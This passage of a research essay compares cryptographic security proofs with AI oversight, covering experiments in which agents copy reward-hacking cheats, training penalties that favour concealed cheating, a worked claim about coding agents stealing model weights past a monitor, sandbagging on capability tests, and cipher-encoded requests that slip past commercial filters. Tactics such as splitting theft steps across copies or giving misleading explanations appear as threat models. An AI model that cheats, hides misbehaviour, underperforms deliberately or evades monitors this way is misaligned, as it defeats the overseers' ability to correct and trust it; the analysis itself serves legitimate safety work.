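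The agents were wrong about both the check and the risk. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't look at how they got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until a week after activity on the board had died down. η therefore represents only what the agents believed, and nobody has measured it. Graber notes that agents who watched others attack for days without consequences would probably lower their estimate.

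Graber's first version of the model fitted the timing of the attack worse than a simple S-shaped curve did. It fitted much better when he gave the agents a range of beliefs about the check and fed in the times of six discoveries that made the attack easier. He had to supply these times because a handful of coordinating agents made the discoveries, and his model describes only the hundreds who responded. In one of the best-fitting versions, the agents do not interact. They join the attack at about the same time because they all learn of the same discoveries, and each decides separately whether joining is now worthwhile.

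### Agents that copy a rejected cheat

Other explanations of the attack give more weight to influence between agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behaviour spread through the group, but says it is unclear how strong the effect was. Agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

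An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

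When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat later cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

News that a cheat had failed only partly discouraged the agents, though it should have deterred them if they were weighing risks. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. In another, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and that the cheat "was penalized". This reduced copying from 96% to 68%, still far above the rate for agents working alone.

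The agents could still have been making a rational calculation. Where an automatic check labelled the submissions, it also rejected honest code, which failed the faulty test. An agent whose cheat was rejected was therefore no worse off than one whose honest code was rejected, and with L near zero, even a small chance of acceptance makes cheating worthwhile. Seeing a cheat also shows an agent how to do it, which reduces the effort required. But the line about the audit mentioned a penalty, and most agents still copied the cheat.

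Vaid thinks agents also treat acceptance as permission. One sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests made 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. An honest teammate's warning helped more if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record listed as accepted.

The incentive calculation treats G, L and ε as fixed features of an agent's situation, but in these experiments, what an agent had seen its teammates do mattered more than whether they had been caught. An overseer who rejects an attempt to cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore cause more cheating than the rejection prevents. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected attempts from the shared record would stop cheating from spreading.

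Some models may not need a deterrent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat himself.

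### Penalties that favour concealment

Developers can also penalise cheating during training, where the penalty can change the model's behaviour without having to work as a deterrent. Hochberg (2026) argues in *Fixed or just hidden?* that such penalties can replace open cheating with cheating that the monitor misses.

In his mathematical model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that a task is impossible. Success earns a reward of 1, and so does any cheating that the monitor doesn't catch. In his main example, the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. Honest work costs 0.05, cheating costs 0.01 and concealment costs another 0.02. The average payoffs before and after the developers withhold the reward for detected cheating are:

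| Action | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Open cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |

The penalty works on tasks that the agent knows it can solve, because honest work now pays best. On impossible tasks, concealed cheating takes over. In general, write d_O and d_K for the probabilities that the monitor detects open and concealed cheating, k for the cost of cheating and c for the extra cost of concealment. Concealed cheating beats open cheating when

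d_O − d_K > c

When this holds, the penalty removes cheating from impossible tasks only if

d_K > 1 − c − k

In the example, the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating.

An agent often can't tell whether a task is possible. The expected reward for honest work is then 0.95 times the probability that the task is possible, so in the example concealed cheating has a higher expected reward once the agent thinks the task has more than about an 8% chance of being impossible.

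At a detection rate of 10%, a fine on top of the lost reward must exceed 8.7 times the reward to make concealed cheating worse than giving up. This is close to the factor of 9 that the incentive condition gives for ε = 0.1. Aumann and Lindell's protocols never accuse an honest party, but real monitors sometimes do. If the monitor also flags 5% of honest behaviour, the fine must exceed 17.4 times the reward. If it flags honest behaviour as often as concealed cheating, no fine is large enough.

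The developers might not notice that the penalty had failed. In the example, the training monitor goes from flagging 29% of episodes to flagging 3%. A second monitor, which is kept out of training and detects 60% of concealed cheating, still flags 18% of episodes. Hochberg proposes comparing two such monitors to test for concealment, but the test fails if the agent's tricks also work on the second monitor.

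If the developers repair the flaw that made cheating possible, even concealed cheating earns no reward, but they can repair only the flaws they find. They can also reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, and check a sample of the reports. In simulations of a small neural network, concealed cheating persisted in 50 of 100 runs when this reward began together with the penalty, whereas 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting when the reward came first. After the July attack, OpenAI began to reward its models for correctly identifying broken tasks. It also leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, because penalising the sample might teach the model to hide the flagged behaviour.

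Hochberg has not tested his threshold conditions on language models, but he reanalysed 266 published training runs in which two small models learned to write code. The models were rewarded for passing a visible test and penalised when a probe of their activations suggested deception. In 119 runs, the model ended with a low deception score. In 75 of these, its pass rate on the visible test was still more than ten percentage points higher than its pass rate on all the tests, including hidden ones, so a low score was poor evidence of honest work.

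The runs don't show that penalties increased concealment. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty. The penalties also applied from the start of training, whereas in Hochberg's model, developers add the penalty after cheating has become common.

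## Stating a monitoring claim with its limits on the attacker

A detection rate means little without a description of the agent being monitored, since the same monitor may catch open cheating far more often than concealed cheating. A full monitoring claim would state the attacker's computation, number of attempts, knowledge and allies, and then bound the chance that harm gets past the monitor. The security game that Villa and colleagues published in March 2026 is a useful template, although they designed it for attackers outside the model.

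### A security game for language models

Villa and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into two phases. In the learning phase, a procedure gathers data and the developer trains a model on it, in one or more rounds. In the inference phase, the model takes a prompt and a context and produces a result. The context is whatever the application adds to the prompt, such as standing instructions or a retrieved email. A rule φ, the validity predicate, determines whether a result is correct, useful and harmless, though Villa and colleagues accept that nobody can write φ as a program.

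Four kinds of flag specify the adversary's powers. One lets it see the model after a given round of learning, and another lets it replace the training data for a round. A third lets it query the finished model, and a fourth lets it write the context as well as the prompt. The game then has four steps:

1. The developer trains the model, and the adversary watches or interferes in the rounds where the flags allow it.
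2. The adversary studies or queries the finished model, again if the flags allow it.
3. The adversary writes a prompt and, if it has that power, a context.
4. The model produces a result. The adversary wins if the result is invalid under φ.

A further rule excludes trivial wins, such as when an adversary that controls all the training data teaches the model that elephants can fly and then asks whether they can.

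Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, so the game needs a baseline. A system is *p-complete* if any efficient procedure that writes prompts and contexts without seeing the model gets a valid result with probability at least p. The adversary's advantage is

advantage = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p)

Suppose a model gives invalid results 3% of the time, and an attacker can raise that to 10%. The attacker's advantage is the difference, 0.07. The system is secure for a given set of flags if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε.

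Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem about systems with two parts. A proposer suggests a result, and a checker reads it along with the prompt and context and accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the user gets an empty result. The two parts have different duties. For example, the proposer might have to be useful while the checker has to stop anything harmful. If the parts are p₁-complete and p₂-complete, the combined system is p-complete for some

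p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

so two parts that are each right 95% of the time make a system that is right at least 90% of the time. The same holds under attack. If an attacker can make the proposer fail in 4% of games and the checker in 3%, it can make the combination fail in at most 7%.

The errors add up because neither part can make up for the other's failure. But the bound doesn't require the parts to fail independently, so it holds even if the same prompt tends to defeat both. The proof seems to require that an empty result count as valid after a correct rejection. Otherwise an attacker could win without defeating either part, by asking for something the checker is right to refuse. Villa and colleagues expect the checker to be about as complex as the proposer, and they cite Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters that use little computation as a reason this may be inevitable.

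### When the model is the attacker

The checker is a kind of monitor, but the game gives the attacker the wrong role for a misaligned model. The attacker in the game writes prompts and waits for a bad answer, whereas a misaligned model receives prompts and writes the bad answer itself. Several parts of the game therefore have to change:

| Part of the game | Outside attacker | Model as attacker |
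|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task | The attacker | Users and overseers |
| The attacker's move | A prompt, and perhaps a context or training data | Reasoning, answers and actions |
| What the attacker may see or query | The model | The monitor |
| Baseline for mistakes | The same model when nobody attacks it | A trusted model doing the same tasks |
| Winning | One invalid result | Harm that the overseer does not stop in time |

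The baseline is the hardest of these to replace. One can observe how a chatbot behaves when no hacker is present, but a scheming model has no attack-free version to compare it with. A trusted model of similar ability could serve as the baseline, if one existed. Without one, the simplest solution is to set the baseline to zero, so that ε bounds the total probability of harm, including accidents.

The flags also need numerical limits. Villa and colleagues' adversary either can or cannot query the model, and the only limit on its queries is that it must run in polynomial time. For a model that may query its monitor, the number of queries should be a separate parameter, as it is in Bellare and colleagues' definitions. A polynomial-time limit is also of little use for a particular trained model, which has a fixed size, so a concrete limit on its hidden computation is more informative.

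The power to alter training data applies only partly when the attacker is the model itself. A model usually can't choose what its developers train it on, but its answers during training help determine how training changes it, and text it writes may end up in its successors' training data.

### Attackers who control part of the system

Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (*AgentCrypt*, 2025) come closer to treating the model as the attacker. They want to protect private records that AI agents retrieve and pass to each other. They model an agent as a *semi-malicious* adversary, a cryptographic term for a party that follows its protocol but picks its own random numbers instead of drawing them fairly. A language model's text depends on the random numbers that select each token, so an adversary that picks them effectively controls everything the model writes. The adversary does not control the wrapper,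 an ordinary program around the model that encrypts whatever the model sends.

In one example, an assistant agent has to send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, but confuses Aron with Aaron and sends Aaron's salary instead. Aaron's salary is encrypted under a key that only Aaron's manager has, so Alice can't read it.

The wrapper also has to prevent indirect leaks. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's if Charlie doesn't. Either answer would tell her something about Charlie's salary. The wrapper encrypts any result so that only someone entitled to see every record used to produce it can decrypt it. If the model has read a record that the recipient may not see, the wrapper blocks the message, because even the properties of an encrypted message could leak information.

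Karthikeyan and colleagues define security by comparing two worlds. In the real world, the adversary steers an agent that can read the whole database. In the ideal world, a simulator has to produce the same messages using only the records that the adversary is allowed to see. If the adversary can't tell which world it is in, the real agent has revealed nothing beyond those records.

The agents did the right thing in about 84% of the 914 test scenarios, which included attacks, but in only 48% of the scenarios where data had to pass through four hops to reach the right recipient. No private record leaked in any scenario.

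A claim of this kind needs no limit on how deeply the model reasons or how well it knows the wrapper, because the harm is defined exactly, as someone reading a record without permission, and people have tagged every record in advance with who may read it. The claim doesn't cover wrong answers, such as subtly faulty code, because they break no access rule. To catch those, the overseer still needs a monitor that exercises judgement, and such a monitor can make mistakes.

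*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) considers a dishonest trainer who claims to have used only certain data. The trainer controls the code, the data and the computer's memory, and may collude with the program that produces the evidence. But the trainer can compute only in polynomial time, so they can't forge digital signatures. In the practical version, the trainer also can't tamper with a small scrambled program that does the checking.

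The system records short fingerprints of the model's state before and after each training update. After recording them, it draws a random number to decide whether to repeat the update and compare the outcome. In the experiments, it repeated 1% of updates. A trainer who uses undeclared data in a single update will almost certainly escape detection, but the chance of escaping it in k such updates is at most about 0.99ᵏ, or 37% for 100 updates and 0.7% for 500. The trainer can't keep restarting until the draws are favourable, because an abandoned run counts as a failure.

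The probabilities multiply because each check uses a fresh random draw. The proof gives far weaker protection against a change to the weights that the fingerprint misses. The checker then compares one randomly chosen weight per repeated update, so if the change affects only a few thousand of a billion weights, each update has a few chances in a million of revealing it. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, however, the fingerprint detected every attack they optimised to evade it.

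### One claim in full

This example claim uses invented numbers. A company uses copies of a model as coding agents and wants to prevent them from stealing the model's weights. A theft takes three steps: obtaining a password for the storage system, opening a connection to an outside computer, and sending the files. A monitor reads the agents' reasoning and actions. The company claims that, for any strategy within the limits below, the agents' probability of completing a theft in a given month without setting off an alarm is at most ε.

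| Parameter | Limit | How the company could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden computation | Opaque serial depth of at most 12,000, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method, and no memory that people cannot read | Calculate the depth from the model's design |
| Attempts | One plan, after which the company has either stopped every copy or lost the weights | Keep complete logs and practise shutdowns |
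| Knowledge | The agents know how the monitor works in general, but can't query it or read its weights | Restrict access, and test how well the model predicts the monitor's decisions |
| Cooperating copies | Up to 100, which share an aim and communicate only through logged text | Isolate the copies and search the logs |
| Willingness to risk detection | No limit | None needed |

The last row means the claim doesn't rely on deterrence. It covers agents that don't care whether they are caught as well as cautious ones.

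Suppose the monitor catches each step with probability 0.9 against the best strategy within these limits. Developers usually have a red team estimate such rates in control evaluations. If the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that all three steps escape is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But if the misses coincide, a monitor that misses the first step will miss the others too, and the chance of missing them all is 0.1. The catch rate for single steps is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell which figure is right. Without evidence about how the misses are related, the company can claim only that ε is 0.1.

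Misses are likely to coincide because the same monitor judges all three steps, often with the same explanation from the agent in view. A monitor that accepts a false explanation for the password will probably accept it for the connection too, just as Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation for almost every action. The agents can also look for a plan whose steps all exploit one weakness, or divide the steps among several copies so that no single transcript looks suspicious. The red team should be allowed to use both tactics when it measures the catch rate.

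Misses can also be partly related. The company can measure how often the monitor misses a step after it has missed the earlier ones. If it misses half of second steps after missing the first, and 80% of third steps after missing both, the chance of escape is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. If the misses coincide for one type of plan in ten and are independent for the rest, a randomly chosen plan escapes with probability about 0.011, or 11 times the figure for full independence. An adversary that knows which type of plan to choose escapes with probability 0.1.

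The company could instead test whole plans. By the 3/n rule, 30 complete plans with no escapes would support a limit of 0.1 with 95% confidence, but a limit of 0.001 would take about 3,000. Multiplying three catch rates avoids those 3,000 trials but relies on an untested assumption.

### More than one plan

The number of attempts also changes the result. Suppose each of the 100 copies carries out a theft at the same time, too quickly for the company to react. The table gives the chance that at least one theft goes unnoticed.

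| How the misses are related | One theft | 100 simultaneous thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent throughout | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| Coincide within each theft, independent between thefts | 0.1 | More than 0.999 |
| Coincide throughout | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Correlation between the steps of one theft helps the attacker. The overseer can benefit when different thefts are correlated, because if every copy tries the same trick, either all of them get past the monitor or none do. The overseer's worst case is that each copy has a separate chance of finding a blind spot that covers its whole plan.

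If the company reacts in time, making many attempts hurts the attacker. Suppose the steps are a day apart and the company stops every copy within an hour of an alarm. If 100 copies take the first step independently, at least one will almost certainly trigger an alarm, and then none will reach the second step. A claim about many copies therefore has to state how quickly the company responds, as well as how often the monitor is right.

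The company can also add checks whose misses are independent by design, as Liu and Sharma do. Suppose it holds each action of these three kinds and, with probability one half, randomly selects it for a person to examine before it proceeds. If that person always recognises a harmful step, all three steps escape both checks with probability at most 0.1 × 0.5³, or about 0.013. This bound holds even if the monitor's misses coincide, but it assumes that the explanation that deceives the monitor won't also deceive the person.

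All of these figures are conditional on the limits in the claim. If the company is only 95% sure that the limits hold, and expects nothing from the monitor when they don't, the overall chance of escape could be as high as

0.05 + 0.95 × ε

With ε at 0.001, that is about 0.051, almost all of it from doubt about the limits. A better monitor would then barely help, so the company should spend its effort on finding out what the system can do.

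### The argument from inability

Developers can support the limits by arguing from inability. They work out what a harmful plan requires, show that the system lacks at least one of those requirements, and conclude that it can't carry out the plan, whatever its aims. For example, if stealing the weights took 100,000 dependent steps of planning, a system with a depth of 12,000 would have to write down some of its plan, where the monitor could read it.

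Cryptographers argue similarly when they assume that an attacker lacks the time to factor a large number. Their reductions also cover attacks nobody has thought of, but no such proof connects stealing weights to a minimum number of reasoning steps. Developers can only list the plans they can think of and test whether the model has the abilities those plans seem to need. A plan missing from the list might need much less, and a model may hide an ability during the tests.

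An inability argument can also stop being true as models improve. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why risk rises with capability. Models with stronger hidden reasoning are more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, companies give more capable models more work and wider access, and more capable models are better at evading control. An inability argument that relies on limits in any of these areas needs to be checked again for each new model, and sometimes for a new use of an old one.

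Redwood's author expects the first limit to fail before the others, so that serious misalignment becomes plausible well before models could do enormous damage. This is less likely if models continue to reason in readable text. The author also gives rough guesses of how the danger would grow if companies took no special precautions. Models that make AI research three times faster would pose a risk as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The equivalent figure is about 5% for models that make research ten times faster, and 25% for models that can only just automate it fully. The author calls these numbers very uncertain.

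If the monitor is itself a language model, it may need an inability argument too, because the overseer has to trust that it isn't scheming with the agents. Redwood describes "trustedness evaluations", which assess whether a model can reason in hidden ways well enough for serious misalignment to be plausible. A model that is too weak for that can serve as a trusted monitor. But a weaker monitor will understand less of what a stronger agent does, so choosing one weak enough to trust may lower the catch rate.

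### Capability thresholds at Google DeepMind

Developers already use inability arguments to decide when to start protecting against misalignment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model below all its capability thresholds as acceptably safe because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to serious harm. The company tests this with early-warning evaluations that give the model extra tools and computing time, since a system built on it later may have both.

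The lowest threshold for misalignment concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can find and use details of its own deployment and get around basic oversight so well that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Two higher thresholds concern AI research. A model reaches one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

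Above the lowest threshold, the company can no longer rely only on a model's inability to cause harm. It periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from important uses inside Google, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the chain of thought. It can also accept a model because the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations needed to cause harm. At the higher thresholds, the company requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

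This is a firmer commitment than Google DeepMind made in September 2025, when its *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment levels as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

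The stealth threshold covers some of the parameters in the illustrative claim, since it concerns what a model knows about its situation and how well it can evade checks. But its definition contains no figures for hidden computation, attempts or cooperating copies, so two evaluators could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

Google DeepMind recommends RAND's Security Level 3 or 4 for protecting the weights of models above its research thresholds. These measures are also meant to stop a model from stealing its own weights. The company acknowledges that RAND didn't design the levels for this purpose, and says it uses them because nothing more useful is available.

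### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic makes a more detailed case for each model. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible. Much of the reassurance came from limits on the models' abilities. According to the full Anthropic report (2025), the evidence was strong against plans that would need long, highly reliable work and evasion of detection, and weaker against others. The argument from inability is therefore weaker against a one-line backdoor, which needs neither long work nor much reliability.

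Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a claim headed "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment". The first argument for this claim is that the model has limited reliability on complex tasks. If the model can't manipulate the tests, its good behaviour in them is informative about its alignment.

The argument was harder to make for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that earlier models lacked the covert abilities to hide coherent misaligned goals reliably across heavy use. Anthropic had seen no warning signs of such goals, so it inferred that its training methods tend not to produce them. But it gave this inference less weight than before, because the capability gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessor was unusually large. It also said that lack of access alone was not enough to rule out any of the six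 routes to harm it considered, since the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved.

Anthropic separately estimates the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. For each estimate, it draws on several sources of evidence, which it describes as often independent. However, both estimates use its evaluations of covert abilities. If a model concealed its abilities in those evaluations, Anthropic would underestimate both chances. Multiplying the two estimates would then make the total risk look too small, as with the monitor's three misses.

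Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that, for most kinds of reversible harm inside the company, a misaligned model would probably try many times, often in places that the company monitors, and that the company would detect at least one attempt and respond. If a monitor catches only 30% of attempts but its misses are independent, it will catch at least one of 20 with probability 0.999. If the misses are so correlated that the monitor catches either all 20 attempts or none, the probability is still 0.3. The argument is also much weaker for irreversible harm, where one success is enough.

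In the same report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising…*, 2026). In the four incidents that Anthropic later assessed in detail, the models' actions were visible to anyone reading their transcripts, but the transcripts went unread for too long. Models' inability to hide their actions therefore offers no protection unless someone is checking what they do.

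### OpenAI's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Misalignment is not tracked, so safeguards against it depend on thresholds for other capabilities. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a "High" rating in cybersecurity probably requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale, while a "High" rating in self-improvement requires only security controls.

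This choice makes sense if the feared plan involves breaking into computer systems, because a model that is bad at hacking can't carry it out. It makes less sense for a plan to sabotage safety research, which a model could attempt with ordinary access to the code. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control among its risk tiers, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

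A threshold protects people only if the company acts when a model reaches it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cybersecurity. Some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards that this rating should trigger.

OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out that a newer model had reached "Critical", the highest level. It said it had rated earlier models, including a version of GPT-5.6, no higher than "High". OpenAI could therefore no longer make the inability claim it had relied on. The 2025 framework did not yet specify what should happen at "Critical". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls…* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, tightened its models' network access and began preparing a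 new version of the framework.

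## Where the comparison with cryptography fails

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all base part of their safety claims on what a model can't do, and OpenAI has been unable to extend one such claim to a newer model. Cryptographers make claims of the same form, but their evidence, attackers and definitions differ from those of AI developers.

### No hard problem underneath

No reduction shows that making a trained network misbehave would require solving a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. A language model could start writing insecure code or copying its own weights without anyone learning to factor large numbers or do anything else that experts thought infeasible. The evidence that a model behaves well comes almost entirely from studying the model itself.

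Villa and colleagues hope to bring reductions to AI by splitting a system into modules and proving that the whole is secure if the parts are. Their theorem about a proposer and a checker does this, but it rests on an assumption about the two models, for example that no efficient attacker can make the checker fail in more than 3% of games. Someone still has to establish that figure. In encryption, a proof can rest on a short statement about numbers, which outsiders can try to refute without knowing anything about the cipher.

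Much of the cryptography in daily use has no reduction of this kind either. Nobody has shown that breaking AES, the standard block cipher, would require solving a famous problem in number theory. People trust it because cryptanalysts have attacked it in public since 1998 without finding a practical break. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) says cryptographic systems normally "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Red teams can collect similar evidence about AI monitors.

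That evidence accumulates more slowly for AI. AES has stayed the same for decades, whereas a company may replace its best model after a few months, and failed attacks on one model reveal little about a successor with different weights. A monitoring protocol or an isolated computing environment can stay the same across many models, so evidence about its security can accumulate for longer. But the earlier models provide such evidence only if they tried to escape, whether on their own or because a red team made them try.

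Some methods of oversight, such as Freivalds' test and random audits, rely on unpredictable choices and don't need a reduction at all.

### An attacker that may be stronger than its overseers

Encryption gives the honest parties a huge advantage. Gluch and colleagues describe an extreme case, the time-lock puzzle. Solving one might take a trillion repeated squarings, and nobody knows how to speed them up without two secret primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use a shortcut that needs only about 3,000 multiplications if the product of the primes has 2,048 bits.

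Overseers have no equivalent of the secret primes. In the proof that a fast filter can't protect every model, the attacker makes a puzzle that the filter doesn't have time to solve and hides a harmful request in it. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* reports that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues successfully used a much cruder trick on real products. They wrote forbidden requests in a simple substitution cipher and told the model to decode them before answering. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let the requests through because they couldn't decode them, but the models could.

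Overseers also know less about the attacker's resources. A cryptographer needs an upper limit on the attacker's computing power and can choose a generous one, such as 2⁸⁰ operations. A test of an AI system's abilities gives only a lower limit, because a system that fails to solve a problem may still be able to solve it. The testers may have used a poor prompt, or the system may have failed on purpose.

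A model has a reason to underperform if it expects a high score to bring restrictions. For this reason, the model in the experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research deliberately answered only some of its chemistry questions correctly. Simple statistics can detect clumsy underperformance. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing will get about 50 right. It would score 30 or less by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 tests, so a score that low suggests that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them. This method would not detect a more careful model that aimed for 50 or for its predecessor's score.

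Developers can make underperformance harder by training the model on the task before they test it. Training rewards each success and makes further successes more likely, so the model can keep its score low only by avoiding even occasional successes during training. A model that understands the purpose of the training might manage this. If the ability is dangerous, the training may also create the very ability the developers hoped to rule out.

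Limits that don't depend on the model's cooperation are safer to rely on. Developers can calculate opaque serial depth from a model's design, so the model can't lower the result by underperforming. They can also restrict its memory, its network access and its queries to the monitor from outside. But none of these limits covers skill. Developers can't tell from a bound on depth how good a model is at persuading an engineer to approve a change.

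Attackers in cryptography also get faster computers, but the defender can respond with a longer key, which adds a little computation for the honest parties and a great deal for the attacker. An AI company has no equivalent response. When it trains a larger model, it strengthens the party it has to guard against, and its overseers benefit only indirectly, through better tools or help from models they already trust.

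Interactive proofs may be a better comparison here than encryption, because in them the weak party is the honest one and can still catch a far stronger liar. Overseers also have other advantages, such as access to the weights and the ability to replay an episode. But interactive proofs cover only tasks with an exact description, and the debate protocols that extend them to human judgement need arguments with a suitable structure. For an AI system's other tasks, overseers have no proven way to make up for being weaker.

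### Deciding what counts as a break

In the two-message game, the adversary wins if it identifies which message the challenger encrypted, and a computer can check this. For an AI system, somebody has to judge whether each result was harmful. Villa and colleagues hold that no algorithm can define even correctness or usefulness for systems with many purposes. They imagine an assistant that is asked "what is my next meeting?" and gives the correct but useless reply that it is the one after the current meeting.

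People also disagree about the standard. Villa and colleagues expect users, application developers and regulators to conflict over which results are acceptable, and they note that without regulation the company that develops a model decides what counts as true or ethical. Goldwasser told Quanta Magazine that when she first looked into alignment, she didn't know what "aligning with human values" meant, since human values "seem to be a moving target".

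Researchers had already struggled with a simpler version of this problem in image recognition. Gluch and colleagues explain that early threat models limited an attacker to tiny changes, measured as a distance between the original image and the altered one. Those models were too weak, because a few stickers on a stop sign can exceed any plausible limit on distance, though every driver still sees a stop sign. With no limit at all, the attacker could repaint the sign as a yield sign, and then no classifier could do better than chance. People want to allow any change that leaves it a stop sign, but nobody knows how to define that mathematically. The abstaining defence removes the need for such a definition by letting the classifier decline to answer.

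Another option is to make separate claims about harms that people can define exactly. Villa and colleagues let their rule φ combine several rules, each of which a system can meet or break independently. "No copy of the weights has left the company's network" is precise enough for a security game, and a claim about it stays precise even if another rule, such as "the advice is fair", is vague. AgentCrypt, the encrypting wrapper for AI agents, could offer its guarantee because it protected only records that people had already tagged with permissions.

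This approach loses coverage. A system that can't steal its weights might still give slightly bad advice about safety research for a year. Cryptographers also started with inadequate definitions and improved them after examples such as the leaking card game, but they were trying to protect a fixed thing, the content of a message. A list of harms will need new entries as people find new uses for AI and change their minds about what they want from it.

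### An adversary that its developers make

Cryptographers take the attacker as given, but if an AI system is an attacker, its developers made it one, usually by accident. Theorems about worst-case models don't establish how likely that accident is.

The filter theorem shows only that a malicious replacement exists for each honest model. In Gluch and colleagues' notes, this replacement is a wrapper around the honest model. The wrapper has to recover hidden random numbers from the wording of a prompt, find a time-lock puzzle in them, solve it with a long series of squarings, decrypt the result and check whether the decrypted text is a harmful request.

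Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a model that does the squarings. Training changes a network in many small steps, mostly in directions that immediately earn a little more reward, and a model that has learned to do half of the squarings earns no extra reward. Training also seems unlikely to produce undetectable backdoors, because they need a key and nothing in training rewards choosing and hiding one.

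Still, developers shouldn't dismiss a theorem because its example is contrived. Fairoze and colleagues published a working attack inspired by the filter theorem only a few months after it. They attacked ordinary commercial models with no malicious wrapper. The proof had identified a real weakness, the gap in ability between filter and model, which the attack exploited with few resources.

Training might also produce low-computation ways to evade a monitor, since penalties for detected misbehaviour can favour misbehaviour that the monitor misses. An adversary that emerged this way would probably use something closer to a misleading explanation than to a time-lock puzzle. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens, because a theorem can only rule out a guarantee that covers every possible model.

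Unlike cryptographers, AI developers can also change the adversary when it is their own model, because they choose its design, training data and rewards. OpenAI, for instance, now rewards its models for pointing out broken tasks, which removes one incentive to cheat.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting a theft and a monitor misses 10% of thefts. The risk of a successful theft is then 1%. If better training reduces the chance of an attempt to 1%, the risk falls to 0.1%. To get the same reduction from monitoring alone, the company would have to raise the monitor's catch rate from 90% to 99%. A worst-case claim leaves out the benefit of the training because it assumes that the model attacks.

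Ignoring the benefits of training seems wasteful, but the chance that a model attempts an attack is much harder to measure than the chance that a monitor catches one, because a model that is waiting to attack looks harmless. Training can also teach a model to hide its attempts, which makes attacks appear less likely while making the monitor worse at catching them. The worst-case claim matters more in Irving's Adversaria, while the training matters more in his Basinland.

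### One system of fixed size

An asymptotic theorem describes what happens as some quantity grows without limit, but a company deploys one model with a fixed number of parameters. A recent result shows how much these two cases can differ.

The *exponential time hypothesis* is about the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Theorists have used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

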